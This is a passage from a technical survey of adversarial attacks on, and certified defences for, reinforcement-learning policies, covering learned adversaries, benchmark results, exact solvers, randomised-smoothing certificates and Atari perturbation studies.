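V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Here p is the probability of moving to s′, and R is the reward. The V on the right is also the value under attack, so the adversary accounts for what it can do later. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess converges to the solution.

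For the robot with three routes from the previous section, the equation gives the ledge a value of 0 instead of 9.9 once the budget reaches 0.03. The worst-case return from the start is 10 for budgets below 0.02, 9 between 0.02 and 0.04, and 0 above 0.04. The minimum perturbation for causing a fall is therefore 0.04, the smallest per-step budget with which some attack plan succeeds. Finding this minimum requires solving the fixed-budget problem at several values of ε.

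Robust policies are harder to define in this model than in an ordinary decision process, which always has a policy that is best in every state. With an adversary, there may be no such policy, because doing better in one state can require doing worse in another. In one three-state example, the policy that is optimal without an attack earns no reward under attack, while a policy that acts at random still earns some.

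The model also yields a bound on the damage. The largest loss of value in any state is at most

2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest reward) × D,

where D is the largest change in the action probabilities that an allowed perturbation can cause, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences. The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a D of just 0.01 gives a possible loss of 198, although no policy can earn more than 100. Its use is as a reason to keep D small during training, not as a guarantee.

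#### Training the adversary

Solving the equation exactly requires a small set of states. For larger problems, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains the adversary by reinforcement learning, using the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The adversary is a network that outputs a perturbation, which the attack clips to the budget and adds to the agent's observation. The attack needs no gradients from the agent. Later work calls the method SA-RL.

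A grid-world example in the same paper separates weakness in the policy itself from weakness in a neural network. The agent uses an exact table of values instead of a network, but an adversary that can shift the agent's observed position by one cell still makes it walk into a trap repeatedly. The policy is optimal when the observations are correct, but it has no protection against small errors in them.

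SA-RL works poorly on images because its adversary has to choose a value for every pixel. PA-AD, introduced by Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, splits this task in two. A trained "director" chooses how the agent's action probabilities should shift, which takes at most 18 numbers in an Atari game. An "actor", which needs no training, then looks for the perturbation within ε that shifts the probabilities as far as possible in that direction. Sun and colleagues prove that some optimal attack always has this form, so the search can ignore smaller shifts without missing the optimum. However, the attacker needs access to the agent's network.

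Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, ran both methods, along with simpler attacks, on agents with ordinary training in four simulated walking and running tasks. The table shows average returns, with one ℓ∞ budget per task:

| Task and ε | No attack | Random noise | Largest action change | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
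| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,081 | 2,923 | 1,763 | 79 | 823 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,662 | 4,628 | 4,507 | 719 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 5,048 | 4,463 | 918 | −213 | −69 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 5,381 | 5,329 | 1,768 | −1,398 | −3,107 |

On Walker2d, an attack that changed the action as much as possible at every step reduced the agent's return by 3%. The trained adversaries reduced it by 85% and 93% with the same budget. A tester who had tried only the first attack would have called the policy robust. The negative returns on HalfCheetah and Ant are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' own tests on these tasks, in which earlier attacks made the robot stop and the trained adversary made it move backwards.

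Sun and colleagues reported that PA-AD beat all earlier attacks, but here SA-RL was stronger on Hopper and HalfCheetah. Observations in those tasks have only 11 and 17 dimensions, so PA-AD's smaller search space brings little benefit. On Ant, which has 111, PA-AD did far more damage than SA-RL. A trained adversary may have learned badly, so the agent's return against it is only an upper bound on the worst-case return. Running several adversaries and keeping the lowest return gives a tighter bound.

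Agents can also train against such adversaries. When Li and colleagues did this on HalfCheetah, the worst return under attack rose from −213 to 1,079, but the return without an attack fell from 5,048 to 1,412. They attribute the loss to the training process, which gets stuck at robust but mediocre policies. In their version of the model, where perturbations may not alter the optimal action, there is a policy that is best both with and without an attack.

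### What the 2026 policy benchmarks report

Two benchmarks from June 2026 test a range of budgets ε and report the area under a curve. The curve shows return at each ε rather than the share of unchanged actions. Per-step distances aren't enough to compute this curve, because a changed action leads to different states, so each value of ε needs new episodes.

Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, tested six agents at five budgets from 0 to 0.05. With four attack settings, one of them no attack, and eight defence settings, this made 192 combinations and 115,200 episodes. They divide the area under each return curve by the area without an attack, so that 1 means no loss. For agents with no defence, the scores were:

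| Task | Agent | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| LunarLander | SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
| LunarLander | PPO | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |
| Highway driving | DQN | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.001 |
| Highway driving | SAC | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.003 |
| Highway driving | PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

SAC and PPO are two other training algorithms, and JSMA is an attack that changes only the two most influential inputs at each iteration. Mohan and colleagues warn that the PPO lander performed poorly even without an attack, so its scores above 1 aren't a sign of robustness. The highway PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 in every combination, including those with defences that distort the observation. An agent that always takes the same action would produce that result.

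PGD did less damage than FGSM to the DQN lander, although it is normally the stronger attack, possibly because of its settings. PGD took ten steps of ε/10, so without a random start, an entry of the perturbation reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step, while FGSM always goes to the edge. The SAC and DQN rows aren't directly comparable because the attacks limited the ℓ2 norm for agents with continuous actions and the ℓ∞ norm for the others.

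Some defences did more harm than the attacks. Averaging the last three observations cut the highway SAC agent's score from about 1 to 0.53, and clipping unusual observations pushed the DQN lander's score below zero. Averaging did help the SAC lander, raising its score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752.

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents of the Dreamer family on 20 simulated robot tasks. These agents learn a model of how their environment changes and carry an internal memory from frame to frame. The benchmark runs single-step and ten-step attacks with five objectives, and scores each agent by dividing the area under its return curve by a fixed maximum score. On ten control tasks, the most robust agent scored 0.82 under random noise and 0.35 under the attack that lowered its score most.

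That attack lowers the agent's own estimate of its prospects. It was the strongest objective in 32 of the 80 pairings of agent and task. Making the agent's choice of action more random was strongest in 28, and changing the action distribution as much as possible was strongest in 12. The success of lowering this estimate is surprising because, as Tekgul and Marchal pointed out, it is an indirect way to cause bad actions. It may work because a false observation also enters the agent's memory and affects later decisions. Zhang and colleagues found that attacking the first half of an episode did more damage than attacking the second half, which fits this account.

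Both benchmarks attack each observation separately. Neither reports results for an adversary trained over whole episodes, such as SA-RL or PA-AD, so their curves may lie well above the worst-case return.

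## Lower bounds: exact solvers and certificates

Every attack described so far gives only an upper bound on the minimum distance, and an attack's failure to find an adversarial example doesn't prove that none exists. For example, Carlini-Wagner failed on 97% of images for one digit classifier, while ALMA succeeded on all of them.

Claiming that a policy keeps its action under every perturbation up to some size requires a proof, called a certificate. The size it covers, the certified radius, is a lower bound on the minimum distance. If the certified radius is 0.01 and an attack succeeds at 0.05, the minimum distance lies between the two. An exact solver finds the minimum distance itself, but needs far more computation.

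### Exact distances on a small network

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) uses Reluplex to compute true minimum distances. Given an image, a target label and a distance, Reluplex either finds an input within that distance that gets the target label or proves that none exists. A binary search narrows down the minimum distance, starting with limits of zero and the Carlini-Wagner distance and stopping when the limits are within 0.001 of each other.

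Their digit classifier had fewer than 100 hidden units, because the solver could handle only a few hundred at the time. They attacked ten images with nine target labels each, on an ordinary version of the network and on one with adversarial training. Many searches ran out of time. The distances below are averages over the completed ones:

| Training and norm | Completed searches | Carlini-Wagner | True minimum | Average gap |
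|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The third row includes too few searches to tell us much. In the other rows, the attack came close to the true minimum on average, but in many individual cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the perturbation the attack found. In those cases, gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and settled in a local minimum. Restarting from random nearby points didn't help much, but descent found the true minimum when it started a small step closer to it.

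The 12% figure probably understates the attack's error. On the ordinary network, the average Carlini-Wagner distance was 0.042 for the completed ℓ∞ searches and 0.063 for all 90, so the solver mostly finished cases where the decision boundary was close to the input. On a digit classifier with ℓ∞ adversarial training, ALMA found ℓ2 boundary crossings at less than half the Carlini-Wagner distance.

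Exact distances can also test a defence against all attacks at once. On the 35 cases that Reluplex completed for both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Measured with Carlini-Wagner alone, the factor would have been 4.3, a slight overestimate. In 7 of the 35 cases, though, adversarial training reduced the minimum distance, by 12.8% on average.

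### Mixed-integer programming and larger networks

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, found minimum distances two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. They wrote the network as a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take a ReLU unit whose input z lies between l and u. Its output y satisfies

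y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

Setting a = 0 forces y to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces y to equal z, so a is the unit's on-off switch. The unit is always on if l is positive and always off if u is negative, so neither case needs a switch.

Most of the speed comes from eliminating switches. The method first computes l and u for every unit, assuming the input stays within ε of the original image. It starts with interval arithmetic and uses slower linear programming only for units that could still be either active or inactive. In one classifier with 4,804 units, an average of 121 could be either at ε = 0.1, and the solver took 3.5 seconds per image. In another with the same architecture but PGD-based adversarial training, 546 could be either, and the solver took 136 seconds.

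The exact results showed that PGD missed some adversarial examples. For the first of these designs, trained for a budget of 0.4, PGD found adversarial examples for 39.2% of test images, but they existed for 49.0%. PGD was most likely to miss them when an image's minimum distance was close to the budget.

The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues checked had 107,496 units and classified CIFAR-10 photographs. At ε = 8/255, the solver hit its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of images, but the network had been trained to be easy to verify, and it misclassified 73% of images without any attack. The standard Atari Q-network has 21,632 ReLU units, which puts policies within reach by size alone, but the number of units that can switch between active and inactive matters more than the total. That number grows with ε, so checking one small ε is much easier than searching for the minimum. These figures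 are several years old, so exact solvers today can handle at least this much.

A faster approach lets the variable a take any value between 0 and 1. The problem becomes purely linear, but it includes outputs that the real network can't produce. The resulting lower bound is valid but often loose. On small networks that classify digits, the best bound of this general kind was less than half the true ℓ∞ minimum, so a network that is safe up to 0.1 might be certified for less than 0.05.

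### SA-DQN and the dispute over its certificate

SA-DQN, from the 2020 work on state-adversarial decision processes, applies this kind of relaxation to a policy. It adds a penalty to a deep Q-network's training loss when a perturbation within ε could raise another action's value above that of the preferred one. One version estimates the worst perturbation with PGD, and another bounds its effect with a convex relaxation.

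To certify a state s, the relaxation computes a lower bound on

Q(s + δ, a*) − Q(s + δ, a)

over every δ with an ℓ∞ norm of at most ε, for each alternative action a. If all of these bounds are positive, no such perturbation changes the action in s. Suppose the lead is 0.5 in one state and the bound is 0.1. The action there is certain to stay the same. In another state the lead is 0.2 and the bound is −0.3. That leaves the question open, since the true worst case might be a lead of 0.05 or a deficit of 0.1.

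The certificate therefore covers one action in one state at one ε. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) also describes it as a state-level certificate. It gives a "yes" or an "unknown" instead of a distance, which is probably why *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) lists the method as having no certified radius. Training does not guarantee a "yes" in every state, because the penalty is only one term in the loss and the network can end up with negative bounds in some states.

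Korkmaz reported in 2021 that Carlini-Wagner perturbations overcome this defence. The experiments tested agents trained with SA-DDQN, a variant of the defence, on the Atari games RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. The perturbations changed the agent's preferred action with every entry below 1/255, the level at which Korkmaz describes the agents as certified.

The attack would contradict the certificate only if it succeeded in a state where the bounds were positive. Korkmaz doesn't report how many states the attack succeeded in, or whether any of them had passed the check. If none had, there is no conflict, because an "unknown" state may well have a boundary closer than 1/255. If one had, either the bound computation or the attack's measurements would be wrong, since a correct proof rules out a counterexample. The certificate also applies only to the network it was computed for, not to another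 agent trained in the same way.

The result is good evidence that SA-DDQN agents aren't robust at 1/255 in every state, but it isn't evidence that a certificate was false. Computing the bounds at the attacked states would settle that question. Calling the agents "certified" without giving the share of certified states is misleading.

### A radius from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate using only the network's outputs, so the network's size hardly matters, but it changes the policy. Wu and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the observation many times, average each action's value over the noisy copies, and take the action with the highest average. The guarantee applies to this smoothed policy, not the original one.

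Rescale the averages so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1:

p(a) = (average Q(s, a) − V_min) / (V_max − V_min).

Let p₁ and p₂ be the results for the best two actions. An attacker who shifts the observation by δ wants to lower p₁ and raise p₂. How large δ must be depends on how fast p₁ and p₂ can change as the observation shifts.

The fastest change comes from a function that equals 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. If s is on the side where the function equals 1, at a distance t from the boundary, a share p = Φ(t/σ) of the noisy copies stay on that side, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Moving s straight towards the boundary by r reduces p to Φ((t − r)/σ), so Φ⁻¹(p) falls from t/σ by r/σ. The Neyman-Pearson lemma implies that p can't fall faster for any other function with values between 0 and 1 and the same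 starting p.

After a shift of ℓ2 length r, then, Φ⁻¹(p₁) is at least its old value minus r/σ, and Φ⁻¹(p₂) is at most its old value plus r/σ. The best action stays ahead as long as r is below

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

With σ = 0.1, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.4, this is 0.05 × (1.282 + 0.253), or about 0.077. At that distance, p₁ could have fallen to 0.70 and p₂ could have risen to 0.70.

More noise increases the factor σ/2 but blurs the differences between actions. Wu and colleagues tested nine training methods and found that the right amount of noise depends on the game. Agents in Freeway could tolerate σ up to 1.0, while a σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all agents in Pong. With σ = 0.02, the same p₁ and p₂ would give a radius of only 0.015.

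The radius also varied within a game. In Pong it rose and fell periodically for every training method, and the states with larger radii included those where the ball was flying towards the paddle. This pattern would be reassuring if it is general, because those are the moments when the choice of action matters.

These ℓ2 radii are small for images. A change of 1/255 in each of the 28,224 entries of a stacked observation has an ℓ2 length of 168/255, or 0.66. Certifying a radius of 0.66 with σ = 0.02 would require a difference of about 66 between the two Φ⁻¹ terms, but even p₁ = 0.999 and p₂ = 0.001 give only 6.2. Relaxations like SA-DQN's are more promising for small changes to every pixel.

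### Averaging values or counting votes

The radius depends on V_min and V_max, which nobody knows exactly for a trained Q-network. Sun and colleagues give an example with average values of 3 and −3, σ = 0.1 and 100 noise samples. If the assumed range is −10 to 10, the radius is 0.007. If it is −3.5 to 3.5, the radius is 0.086. (Part of the difference is an allowance for sampling error. With unlimited samples, the first figure would be 0.039.)

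The CROP method estimates the range of the network's outputs from sampled states, and Wu and colleagues clip the outputs to that range before averaging them. The theorem should therefore hold for the clipped policy whatever the original outputs were. Sun and colleagues object that the method may overstate the radius if the true range is wider than the estimate, which seems too strong given the clipping. However, an estimate that is too wide shrinks the radius, and one that is too narrow distorts the values.

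S-DQN, the alternative from Sun and colleagues, avoids the problem by counting how often each action has the highest value across noisy copies of the observation. The shares for the top two actions are p₁ and p₂. Shares of 90% and 10% at σ = 0.1 give a radius of 0.128. The radius doesn't depend on the size of the lead in value, so an action that is always ahead by 0.01 gets as large a radius as one that is always ahead by 10.

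S-DQN also tackles a more serious weakness of smoothing, which is that most Q-networks play badly on noisy images. It places a denoiser in front of the Q-network and trains it to recover the clean observation and to keep the value estimates accurate. The table gives normalised returns, averaged over Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner:

| Agent | No attack | Attack at ε = 0.01 | Attack at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
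| Ordinary DQN | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| SA-DQN | 0.949 | 0.825 | 0.185 |
| SA-DQN with smoothing added | 0.345 | 0.316 | 0.227 |
| S-DQN | 0.989 | 0.818 | 0.377 |

Adding smoothing to a trained SA-DQN agent reduced its return by almost two thirds, even without an attack. A large certified radius around such an agent's actions would be of little use, because many of those actions are bad.

The last two columns come from PGD attacks with an ℓ∞ budget, so they are not certificates. For the smoothed agents, the attack included the noise when computing gradients. In Freeway at ε = 0.05, ordinary PGD reduced S-DQN's score from 34 to 32, while this adapted version reduced it to 6.6.

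For continuous actions, Sun and colleagues certify a range instead of a fixed action. Their smoothed policy takes the median of each action component over the noisy copies. After a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε, the new median lies between two percentiles of the original outputs, Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ). If ε is half of σ, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If a car's braking outputs at those percentiles are 5.5 and 6.5 m/s², the certificate guarantees braking of at least 5.5 m/s².

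### From one action to a whole episode

Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, with a certified radius of 0.08 at 999 of them and 0.002 at the other. An attacker with a budget of 0.01 per step may be able to change the action at that one step. The agent then enters states that the original episode never reached, and the 999 other certificates no longer apply. A certificate for the whole episode has to bound the return over every trajectory the attacker could cause.

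If the environment is deterministic and the budget is below the smallest radius along the episode, no action changes and the return stays the same. For larger budgets, Wu and colleagues search the tree of possible episodes. In each state, they compute a radius for every action rank to find which actions an attacker could cause. If σ = 0.1 and a state's normalised action values are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, the second action becomes possible at a budget of 0.077 and the third at 0.128, so a budget of 0.1 requires two branches from that state. The lowest return over all branches is a guaranteed minimum for the smoothed policy.

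The number of branches can grow exponentially. Twenty states with two possible actions each give about a million episodes. Pruning helps, and over a wide range of budgets the guaranteed return equaled the return under a PGD attack, so neither the guarantee nor the attack could be improved. In Pong, however, the search gave a guarantee above zero only for small σ and a narrow range of small budgets.

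Wu and colleagues also give two bounds that don't need a tree. They treat the noise over all H steps as one long vector, so a per-step budget of ε becomes a total ℓ2 budget of ε√H. With ε = 0.01, H = 100 and σ = 0.1, the total budget is 0.1, equal to σ. The bound on the expected return then allows a loss of √(2/π), or about 80%, of the range of possible returns. The percentile bound is far more useful, because it guarantees that the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the returns with noise alone (Φ(−1) = 0.16).

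An attacker in an episode can react to what has already happened, which a single image doesn't allow, so the proof for classifiers doesn't carry over directly. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) supplied a proof for attackers who adapt. If an agent reaches some return with probability P when it sees only noise, then under any attack with a total ℓ2 budget τ it still does so with probability at least

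Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) − τ/σ).

For P = 0.9 and σ = 0.4, this guarantees 61% at τ = 0.4 and 24% at τ = 0.8. Summing these guarantees over all return levels gives a lower bound on the expected return.

### Training for a better guarantee

*CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) trains agents to score well on this last bound. The per-state radius grows with the best action's lead over the runner-up, so CAMP adds a loss that penalises small leads. Adding this loss directly to Q-learning inflated the action values, so CAMP also trains a second, ordinary Q-network. The main network learns to imitate the second network's choices while widening the leads.

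Each guarantee is an estimate from 10,000 noisy games. The largest gain came in a pole-balancing task where the agent sees its last five observations. With σ = 0.4, CAMP doubled the certified return compared with training on noisy observations alone, for total budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. The task lasts up to 200 steps, so a total budget of 0.4 allows about 0.028 per step (0.4/√200) if the attacker spreads it evenly.

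Gains on Atari games were smaller, and so were the budgets in practical terms. The improvement in Pong was clearest for total budgets between 0.044 and 0.25. Spread evenly over 250 steps and all 28,224 inputs, a budget of 0.25 changes each input by about a fortieth of a grey level. If an attacker used the whole budget on one step, each input would still change by only about 0.4 of a grey level.

CAMP improved certified return without making every action secure. Over 10,000 pole-balancing games, the smallest lead was zero for agents trained on noise alone and at most about 0.0002 for CAMP agents. Wang and colleagues count this as an improvement, but it is still practically a tie in a task with returns of up to 200. In some states, a minute perturbation would probably still switch the action. If the values are accurate, switching actions in a near-tie loses almost no return, so an agent can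 have a good guarantee for the episode and a tiny radius in some of its states.

An expected return can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, instead certify

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)],

where R is the return and β is negative. A policy that always earns 5 scores 5. One that earns 0 or 10 with equal chance has the same average, but at β = −0.5 it scores only 1.4.

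Li and colleagues bound how far an attack can shift the distribution of noisy observations, and then find the worst score that any shift of that size could cause. For an ℓ1 budget of ε, the attacker can move at most a fraction 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1 of the probability. The derivation assumes that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. The 2021 proof for adaptive attackers supports this assumption, because it reduces the worst ℓ2 attack to one that uses its whole budget at the first step, but Li and colleagues don't prove that the same reduction holds for their own objective.

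The experiments varied the β used in training separately from the β used in the certificate. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task, the certified bounds on ordinary expected return improved as the training β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. Cautious training usually beat risk-neutral training, especially at large budgets. The large-budget results are somewhat suspect, because with the σ of 0.05 used here, an ℓ1 budget of 0.2 already lets the attacker move 95% of the probability, and the tests went up to 1. At such large budgets, the comparison probably mostly reflects how bad each policy's worst returns are.

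A machine-maintenance task suggests why caution helps. The best policy repairs the machine once its wear passes a threshold, and cautious training lowers that threshold. A badly worn machine is then well above the threshold, so an error in the wear reading is less likely to change the decision. With β at −0.8, the agent repaired too early and too often, and the cost of the extra repairs brought the guaranteed return back down.

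## Measurements on Atari policies

Certificates for Atari policies cover only tiny perturbations, so most of what researchers know about where these policies switch actions comes from attacks. Korkmaz wrote three of the main studies and co-wrote a fourth. Nearly all the agents are variants of double DQN, a version of DQN that is less prone to overestimating action values. The studies mostly use minimum-perturbation attacks to find the directions in which a policy is sensitive, and then examine those directions. None of the four lists minimum distances.

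### A fragmented boundary around one frame

Kos and Song found the patchwork around a Pong frame using an agent trained with A3C, an algorithm that learns action probabilities directly. They made the same kind of map after retraining the agent on observations with random noise or FGSM perturbations. The retrained agents withstood FGSM perturbations, including some much larger than those they trained on. Their maps looked even more fragmented, though, so an agent can evidently resist one attack without having a smooth boundary.

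Some of the fragmentation may be sampling noise. The agent chooses its actions at random, so Kos and Song sampled seven actions at each point and plotted the most common one. If two actions have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the less likely one is plotted 29% of the time, which would produce speckles even where the probabilities change smoothly. The map also covers only one frame.

Another of their experiments suggests that a sensitive direction computed for one frame still works on the frames that follow. At ε = 0.001, computing a new FGSM perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it in between harmed the agent as much as computing one for every frame. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, though, so this tests reuse only on similar frames.

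### One direction for a whole episode

In 2022, Korkmaz tested whether a direction from one state also works in unrelated states, using Carlini-Wagner and elastic-net perturbations rescaled to a fixed ℓ2 length κ. Korkmaz set κ so that Gaussian noise of the same length did little harm. In the "fresh" setting, the attack computes a new direction in every state. In the "reused" setting, it takes one direction from a random state in one episode and applies it throughout another. The harm is

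impact = (clean score − perturbed score) / (clean score − worst score),

where the worst score comes from choosing the worst action in every state. The averages over ten episodes were:

| Game | Noise | Fresh, Carlini-Wagner | Fresh, elastic-net | Reused, Carlini-Wagner | Reused, elastic-net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| RoadRunner | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
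| JamesBond | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| TimePilot | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Pong | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single elastic-net direction did far more harm than noise in all six games. A single Carlini-Wagner direction did so in three or four games, but was not clearly more harmful than noise in BankHeist and JamesBond. Most standard errors are below 0.06, so ten episodes are enough to establish the large differences. They don't show how much retraining the agents would change the results.

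The impacts are not minimum distances, because rescaling discards the length of the perturbation that the attack found. Korkmaz also gives no number for κ. Two policies with an impact of 0.9 could have decision boundaries at very different distances.

Gaussian noise is also a weak baseline. Noise with an ℓ2 norm of 1, spread over the 28,224 entries of a stacked observation, changes each entry by about 0.006. A sparse perturbation with the same norm could change 100 entries by 0.1 each. Elastic-net perturbations tend to be sparse, so part of their effect may come from concentrating the change in few entries rather than from their exact direction. Shuffling the perturbation's pixels would test this, because it keeps the sizes of the changes but destroys their pattern.

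### Why repetition did more harm in JamesBond

In JamesBond, fresh elastic-net directions had an impact of 0.10, compared with 0.61 for one reused direction. Korkmaz found that the fresh perturbations made the agent choose different actions in different states, whereas the reused one consistently pushed it towards action 12. The player has to jump over obstacles to survive, and repeating action 12 keeps the jumps too short.

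Suppose the agent clears an obstacle if it takes the right action at least once in 20 frames. If its mistakes are scattered and it takes the right action 10% of the time, it fails at about 12% of obstacles (0.9²⁰). If it repeats the same wrong action, it fails at all of them. In CrazyClimber, the agent similarly got stuck in a position where almost any other action would probably have freed it.

Korkmaz also counted which actions the policies switched to. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the switches were to a single action, compared with 38% in BankHeist, 35% in JamesBond and 19% in TimePilot. In RoadRunner, 28% were to the two actions that move the player directly left, compared with about 12% if the switches had been spread evenly over the 17 alternatives. The linear example from the section on objectives behaves the same way, because shifting the input along one action's weight vector raises that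 action's score in every state.

Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues provide the best independent evidence for reusable perturbations. They used DeepFool to build each fixed perturbation from one recorded episode, keeping only the states where the choice of action mattered most. They stopped once the perturbation changed the action in 95% of those states.

They tested DQN, PPO and A2C agents on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. The fixed perturbation, with a separate pattern for each position in the frame stack, reduced the return by more than half in all nine cases at ε = 0.004, about one grey level. At 0.01 it wiped out the agents' performance in every case except PPO on Freeway. Random noise had little effect. However, these perturbations combine information from many states, so the results don't confirm that a direction from a single state is enough.

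CopyCAT, an attack that Schott and colleagues describe in their survey, deliberately creates the kind of push that Korkmaz found in JamesBond. For each action, it computes a fixed perturbation that makes that action as likely as possible across a set of recorded observations. Schott and colleagues rate fixed perturbations as less effective than those tailored to each observation. JamesBond is an exception because Korkmaz's tailored perturbations were designed only to change the action, not to cause a harmful one.

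### From one game to another

Korkmaz also added directions from one game to the observations in another:

| Game under attack | Elastic-net direction from another game | Carlini-Wagner direction from another game |
|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| RoadRunner | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| JamesBond | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| TimePilot | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Pong | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The elastic-net directions transferred to every game, and in JamesBond the direction from another game did more damage than the game's own. The Carlini-Wagner directions transferred much less consistently. In three of the six games, a direction from another game did no more damage than noise, and in CrazyClimber the impact fell from 0.96 with the game's own direction to 0.04 with one from another game.

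Korkmaz concludes that the agents rely on shared "non-robust features", patterns that help a network choose actions but that small changes can alter. On this view, the patterns come from the games and not from any one agent. But the agents also have the same input format and training method, and similar network designs, so whatever game they play, they could have the same low-level weaknesses, such as filters that respond strongly to certain textures.

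A further test in Pong applied directions from one double-DQN architecture to four variants, including the original. The impact was 1.0 for directions from Pong and at least 0.97 for directions from other games. This can't show whether features learned from the games explain the transfer, because the four networks are closely related and almost any direction ruins a Pong agent's performance. Computing perturbations on an untrained network would be more informative. If they transferred equally well, learned features could not be the reason.

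Huang and colleagues had already measured transfer within a game. They computed FGSM perturbations on one agent and applied them to agents trained from a different random initialisation, then to agents trained with a different algorithm. The attack weakened with each change, but perturbations transferred between algorithms still reduced the score significantly in most games. With an ℓ1 limit, they usually worked almost as well as perturbations computed on the target itself. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Tekgul and colleagues tested perturbations from one game on another, so the evidence for transfer between games comes mainly from Korkmaz.

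### Agents trained to resist perturbations

Directions computed on ordinary agents also harmed SA-DDQN agents, which had trained to resist perturbations. The impacts in Korkmaz's tests were:

| Game | Noise | Direction from the same game | Direction from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| BankHeist | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Pong | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

An attacker would not need access to the defended agent to do this. SA-DDQN trains against changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, while Korkmaz fixed the perturbation's ℓ2 length, which allows larger changes to individual pixels. The result therefore doesn't show that the defence failed within its intended limit.

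Tekgul and colleagues tested agents with the same kind of defence at stated ℓ∞ budgets. In Pong, all five of their attacks reduced an undefended DQN agent's score from 21 to about −20 or −21 at ε = 0.01. The defended agent still scored 21 at that budget, but at 0.02 it scored between −14.6 and −21. In Freeway, the defended agent still scored about 30 at 0.02 and 21 at 0.05, while the undefended agent fell from 34 to 4 or less at 0.01. Robust training therefore protected the agents in both games, but in Pong the protection failed somewhere between 2.5 and 5 grey levels (ε = 0.01 and 0.02).

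#### Coarser patterns

Robust training also changes the spatial frequencies of the smallest perturbations. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies form broad patches of light and dark and high frequencies form fine detail. In 2021, Korkmaz ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on ordinary and SA-DDQN agents in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, and measured how much of each perturbation's energy lay at each frequency. On average, the perturbations for SA-DDQN agents were more concentrated at low frequencies.

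A possible reason is that robust training teaches a network to ignore fine detail, which leaves only broad patterns for an attacker to use. In a row of eight pixels, for example, a filter that averages neighbouring pixels cancels a perturbation that alternates between +1 and −1, but mostly preserves one with four pixels of +1 followed by four of −1.

Korkmaz infers that the robust agents may be more sensitive to low-frequency changes. But a spectrum describes a perturbation's shape, not its size, so a robust agent could require a larger perturbation than an ordinary agent at every frequency and still be most vulnerable at the low ones. Korkmaz also kept only perturbations with every entry below 1/255, the limit at issue in the dispute over SA-DQN's certificate. This excludes the states where the robust agent resisted perturbations that small, so its average spectrum describes only the states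 where it was more vulnerable.

### Sensitive directions over time

*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) measured how consistent a policy's sensitive directions are across many states. The method uses gradients rather than computing minimum perturbations. For each state i, let gᵢ be the direction in which the policy's confidence in its preferred action falls fastest. The main sensitive direction G is the unit vector that maximises the average of (G·gᵢ)², so it lies along the line most closely aligned with the gradients overall.

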